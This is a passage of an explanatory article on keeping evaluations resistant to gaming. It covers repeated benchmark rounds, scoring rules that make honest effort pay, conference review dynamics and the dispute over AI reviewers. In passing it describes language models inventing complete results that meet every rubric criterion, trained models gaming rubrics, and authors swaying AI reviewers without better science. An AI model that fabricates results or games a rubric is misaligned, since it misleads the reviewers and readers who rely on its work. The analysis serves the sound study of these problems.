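Real training leaves errors. Suppose ε is 1% and the original data are representative. The vote of three models is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong. The first model is wrong on up to 1% of cases. Those cases make up half of the second model's training data, so the second model gets at most 2% of them wrong. The first two models are therefore both wrong on at most 0.02% of all cases. The same reasoning gives 0.03% and 0.06% for the other two pairs, so the vote is wrong on at most 0.11%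 of cases. In general, three rounds reduce the error from the order of ε to the order of ε².

Further rounds have no such guarantee. Shirali and colleagues proved that the error can stay at ε²/8 or more, however many rounds the organisers run and however they mix the data. As the organisers add new failures to the data, each earlier group of failures makes up a smaller share of it, so a new model can get more of that group wrong and still keep its overall error within 1%.

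With ε at 1%, the floor is only about one error in 80,000 cases. That may not matter if the errors are harmless, but it could if they all concern the same dangerous drug interaction. The proof also relies on a deliberately bad case, so the researchers simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. On average, the vote fell short of a perfect score, although one was possible. On CIFAR-10, runs that started badly tended to keep performing badly.

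Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose 40 of 1,000 yes/no questions have random labels. A model that answers all 40 correctly will still appear to fail about 20 of them. If it also gets 10 other questions wrong, and the next round is built from the questions it appeared to fail, about two-thirds of that round will be mislabeled. OpenAI found something similar when it audited problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model kept failing. Most of the problems it audited had serious faults.

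Shirali and colleagues also describe a design that treats the combined vote from three rounds as a single model and repeats the process three times. This reduces the error to the order of ε³ but takes nine rounds of data collection.

All this concerns whether renewing benchmarks leads to better models. A benchmark can still measure models accurately after it stops leading to improvements. For example, LiveBench's new questions can expose memorised answers even if training on them doesn't improve any model.

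### Making real work pay better than gaming

New questions help less if cheating remains the easiest way to answer them. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out when a scoring rule can make honest effort the best strategy. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, and the evaluator sees only the results of these activities, such as a test score. The person knows the scoring rule and divides the effort in whatever way earns the highest score.

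Their main example is a class in which students can study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose that an hour of each has these effects:

| Activity | Test points | Homework points |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 3 | 3 |
| Cheating on the test | 4 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 5 |

If the test counts for a share *t* of the grade, an hour of studying adds 3 points to the grade, cheating adds 4*t* and copying adds 5(1 − *t*). Studying adds the most when the test counts for between 40% and 75% of the grade. Outside that range, one kind of gaming adds more, copying below 40% and cheating above 75%.

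Now suppose that cheating and copying each earn 7 points an hour. A student who spends half an hour on each gains 3.5 points on both the test and the homework, more than an hour of studying gives on either, so no choice of weights can make studying the best strategy. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can encourage a particular kind of effort if and only if people can't get better results on the measures by replacing it with other activities. If some reasonable scoring rule can encourage that effort, so can a simple weighted sum.

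A rubric is a weighted sum of criteria, so changing its weights can help only while real work has an advantage over faked work on at least one criterion. A language model can invent a complete set of results in less time than the experiments would take, and the invented paper can meet every criterion on a review form. Reweighting the form won't fix this, so reviewers need to see evidence that is hard to fake, such as records that a third party keeps.

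The model assumes that people always want a higher score and calculate perfectly how to get it. Someone who fills in a checklist may only want to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule. Language models don't calculate the best strategy either, because training can reinforce only the kinds of answers they already produce.

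### Keeping the weights uncertain

An evaluator could also hide the scoring rule. Kleinberg and Raghavan don't consider this a robust solution, because people can work out much of the rule from past decisions and because insiders gain an advantage. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) studies a more limited secrecy, in which a worker knows what the employer will measure but not how much each measure will count.

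In their model there are two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. Suppose that a day's work produces 12 units of the easy task or 8 of the hard one, and that the employer wants some of both. The employer can pay £5 per unit for either task, or pay £10 per unit for just one of them and choose it by a coin toss after the work is done:

| How the worker spends the day | Fixed pay | Pay after a coin toss |
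|---|---|---|
| All on the easy task | £60 | £120 or nothing |
| Half on each task | £50 | £60 or £40 |

With fixed pay, the worker does only the easy task. The coin toss leaves the average pay for each choice unchanged, but a worker who dislikes risk may prefer £60 or £40 to an even chance of earning nothing. The employer then gets some of both tasks done without having to know which is easier. But the worker's income becomes uncertain, so the employer may have to pay more to attract anyone. Ederer and colleagues identify conditions under which the uncertain scheme is still better.

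A worker who cares only about average pay will still spend the whole day on the easy task. Reinforcement learning mostly maximizes average reward, which may be one reason Rubric Dropout slowed the decline in quality without stopping it. An author who submits one paper a year has more reason to avoid risk than a company that submits hundreds of AI-generated papers, because the company's good and bad luck will roughly cancel out.

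### How a conference can settle into superficial review

In these models of incentives, the evaluator sets a rule and other people respond to it. At a conference, the reviewers respond to incentives as well. Liu and colleagues therefore model two populations. A share *x* of authors choose and write up their research mainly to get it accepted, while the rest do exploratory work whose reception is less certain. A share *y* of reviews are quick ones that rely on superficial signals, and the rest are careful. In each population, people gradually switch to whatever pays better:

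- advantage of writing for acceptance = α + β*y*
- advantage of reviewing quickly = γ + κ*x*

Here α is the advantage of writing for acceptance when every review is careful, and β is how much it grows as quick reviews spread. Similarly, γ is the advantage of reviewing quickly when all authors do exploratory work, and κ is how much it grows as more authors write for acceptance and add to the reviewers' workload. The advantages change sign at two thresholds:

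*y*\* = −α/β and *x*\* = −γ/κ.

As an illustration, let α = −0.2, β = 0.5, γ = −0.3 and κ = 0.5, in arbitrary units. Nobody has measured these quantities at a real conference. Then *y*\* is 0.4 and *x*\* is 0.6, so authors do better by writing for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are quick, and reviewers do better by reviewing quickly once more than 60% of authors write for acceptance. Both shares fall towards zero when both are below their thresholds, and rise towards 100% when both are above them.

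If only one share is above its threshold, the outcome depends on which population changes first. The rates of change are

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(α + β*y*)

d*y*/d*t* = ρ*y*(1 − *y*)(γ + κ*x*),

where ρ is how fast reviewers react compared with authors. With the numbers above and ρ = 1, the boundary is simple. The community becomes careful if the two shares add up to less than 100%, and superficial if they add up to more:

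| Authors writing for acceptance | Quick reviews | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | Careful |
| 80% | 10% | Careful |
| 70% | 40% | Superficial |
| 80% | 80% | Superficial |

If reviewers react four times as fast as authors, the community that starts at 80% and 10% becomes superficial too. Reviewers switch to quick reviews under the heavy workload before enough authors have returned to exploratory work. Reacting faster can also help, because reviewers return to careful reviewing sooner when most authors do exploratory work.

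Once a community has become superficial, nobody gains by changing alone. With these numbers, an author who goes back to exploratory work loses 0.3, and a reviewer who starts checking carefully loses 0.2. The community can therefore stay superficial even if everyone in it would prefer the careful outcome.

The superficial outcome isn't necessarily worse for science. In an example from Liu and colleagues with different numbers, the conference accepts 65% of submissions in both outcomes. If a paper written for acceptance has 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one, the value per submission falls from 0.65 to 0.39. If it has 1.2 times the value, the figure rises to 0.78. A conference can't tell these cases apart by counting published papers, because the number is the same in each.

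### How large audits and rewards have to be

Suppose the organisers give a share *a* of papers a careful assessment that decides whether they are accepted. Only the other papers can benefit from quick reviews, so the advantage of writing for acceptance becomes

α + β(1 − *a*)*y*.

The share of papers audited, *a*, has to exceed 1 + α/β, or 60% in the illustration, to make the gain from writing for acceptance negative even when every ordinary review is quick. Auditing 30% isn't enough, because authors in a completely superficial community would still gain 0.15 by writing for acceptance. The organisers could instead pay for careful reviews, but the reward would have to exceed γ + κ, or 0.2, to make careful reviewing worthwhile under the heaviest workload.

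Smaller measures can still keep a community near the boundary from becoming superficial. A 30% audit raises the authors' threshold from 40% to 57% quick reviews, and a reward of 0.1 raises the reviewers' threshold from 60% to 80% of authors writing for acceptance. A community with 70% of authors writing for acceptance and 50% quick reviews would become superficial without these measures. With both, it is below the new thresholds and becomes careful. The same measures would not change the outcome for a community where both shares have reached 95%.

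Support can also be temporary if it lasts until the community crosses the boundary, which happens when the share of quick reviews and the share of authors writing for acceptance add up to less than 100%. With a reward alone, more authors keep switching to acceptance-oriented work until fewer than 40% of reviews are quick. If 90% of authors write for acceptance by then, the two shares still add up to about 130%, so the organisers have to continue the reward. Organisers who end a trial after one year because authors haven't changed could therefore be stopping too soon.

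In the earlier example of a conference with 1,000 papers, a decisive check took ten hours and the reviewers had 2,000 hours in total. Auditing 60% of the papers would therefore take 6,000 hours, three times what the reviewers had. Liu and colleagues assume that the audit hours come from outside the reviewer pool, because taking them from the same reviewers would leave even less time for the other papers. Penalties could reduce the share of papers that need auditing, but they suit fabrication better than writing to please reviewers, which breaks no rule.

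Making papers easier to produce can also destabilise a careful community directly. In one variation on Liu and colleagues' example, authors who write for acceptance produce twice as many papers as the others. Authors then gain more by writing for acceptance even when every review is careful, so better reviewing alone can't restore the old balance.

The model's conclusions depend on both links being strong enough. For instance, if authors' work doesn't affect how carefully reviewers check it, the model reaches the careful outcome from both starting points that Liu and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that existing studies don't establish that quick reviews favour acceptance-oriented work in the way the model requires.

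### Whether AI review must resist gaming first

Conferences have to decide whether to use AI reviewers before anyone has settled these questions. Baumann and colleagues argue that today's systems should not produce reviews at all. At a minimum, they say, an AI reviewer must preserve the diversity of expert opinion, and authors must not be able to raise its scores easily without improving the science. Before using such a system, a conference should test it with manipulated papers, including ordinary rewrites. It should also publish the prompts and model versions, and show that any tool for finding errors has an acceptable false alarm rate, since current rates can be as high as 35%. Researchers should revise these requirements as AI and their own values change.

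Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, objects that resistance to gaming can't be achieved. An AI reviewer can reward only the features it can detect, so authors will put more effort into those and less into others. She argues that no fixed list of detectable features identifies good science in every context. For example, if test data have leaked into a model's training data, the model may beat its rivals in every replication even though the claim that it is better is false. A real improvement may also fail to replicate because the benchmark is too small. Features can conflict too, as when Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the established one but at first less accurate.

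Hullman would let AI check for plagiarism, fake citations and missing code, since a paper with these faults isn't what it claims to be. She is much more wary of using features such as preregistration or replication to rank papers by quality. Anyone who proposes such a check should state what it assumes and how it could go wrong. Her example is a check that reruns an analysis with many different reasonable choices and counts how often the result holds:

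| What the developer should state | Hullman's example |
|---|---|
| What the check should reveal | Whether the new technique really is better than earlier ones |
| How reviewers will use it | To send fragile results to an expert, and possibly reject the paper |
| When it can mislead | All the analyses share the same faulty benchmark |
| How reviewers may misread it | As the probability that the claim is true |
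| How authors may adapt | By avoiding methods that work very well in some settings and poorly in others |

Hullman thinks a filter like the one in the last row might have discouraged early work on language models. She also shows that the usefulness of a check depends on the question. In a calculation based on psychology studies, neither statistical significance nor a successful replication helped to decide whether an effect's reported direction was correct, but both helped to decide whether the effect was large compared with the noise.

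Part of this dispute is about wording. Baumann and colleagues' formal condition rules out only systems that authors can manipulate "trivially", while Hullman denies that any system can resist every kind of optimisation, so they can both be right. A conference could reject an AI reviewer that a 25-cent rewrite can sway and still publish the assumptions behind whichever system passes the test.

They do disagree about what to do in the meantime. Hullman opposes a ban because submissions are growing faster than the supply of reviewers. But stating a system's assumptions doesn't make it harder to game, and far fewer authors will exploit a weakness that takes a week of work than one that takes a single prompt. Hullman's argument is therefore a good reason to use AI reviewers before they are perfect, but not to use one that fails an easy test.

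A third proposal is to limit how much any one judgement can affect the decision. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can establish a paper's novelty or importance for certain by the time the decision is due. They want someone else to check that a reviewer's criticism is clear and supported before it counts towards rejection. They also want authors to be able to challenge it. This would limit the harm from mistakes by people and AI, but the extra checks would take time from reviewers who already have too little.

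### Which steps of the arms race have been observed

It is common to describe all this as an arms race in which authors and conferences keep adapting to each other. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, reviewed 230 publications and institutional records to see how much of it has actually happened. They divide the process into six steps:

| Step | State of the evidence |
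|---|---|
| AI makes papers faster and cheaper to produce | Observed on a large scale |
| AI takes over parts of reviewing | Observed on a large scale |
| Authors influence AI reviewers without improving the science | Observed in real manuscripts and reproduced in experiments |
| Conferences introduce checks and rules | Well documented |
| People adapt to the new checks and rules | Much less established |
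| The resulting papers and reviews shape later AI systems | Much less established |

Even strong evidence for individual steps doesn't prove that one causes the next. In the blog post *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Hullman notes that the machine-learning journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives that many every 19. AI probably contributed, but the field may also have grown for other reasons. A conference's announcement of a new rule doesn't show that the rule deters anyone.

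Wang and colleagues count something as an episode of the arms race only if one side's action leads to a response and that response changes people's incentives. Few studies follow a whole episode. Most evidence comes from studies of single steps, so the full cycle is still a hypothesis.

The fifth step matters most for renewal, because it would show how long a new check keeps working. In 2026, ICML used hidden phrases to catch 506 reviewers breaking its rules, in about 1% of all reviews. Liu and colleagues cite a survey after the same conference in which 22.5% of respondents who were not allowed to use language models admitted some use. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the 1% is a share of all reviews, including those by people who were allowed to use the models. The survey may also include minor uses that the hidden phrases couldn't detect. Still, the check probably missed most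 violations even in its first year.

If ICML repeats both the check and the survey, it can begin to measure adaptation. A fall in detected violations would be good news if admitted use fell as well. If admitted use stayed the same, reviewers would probably have learned to avoid the check.
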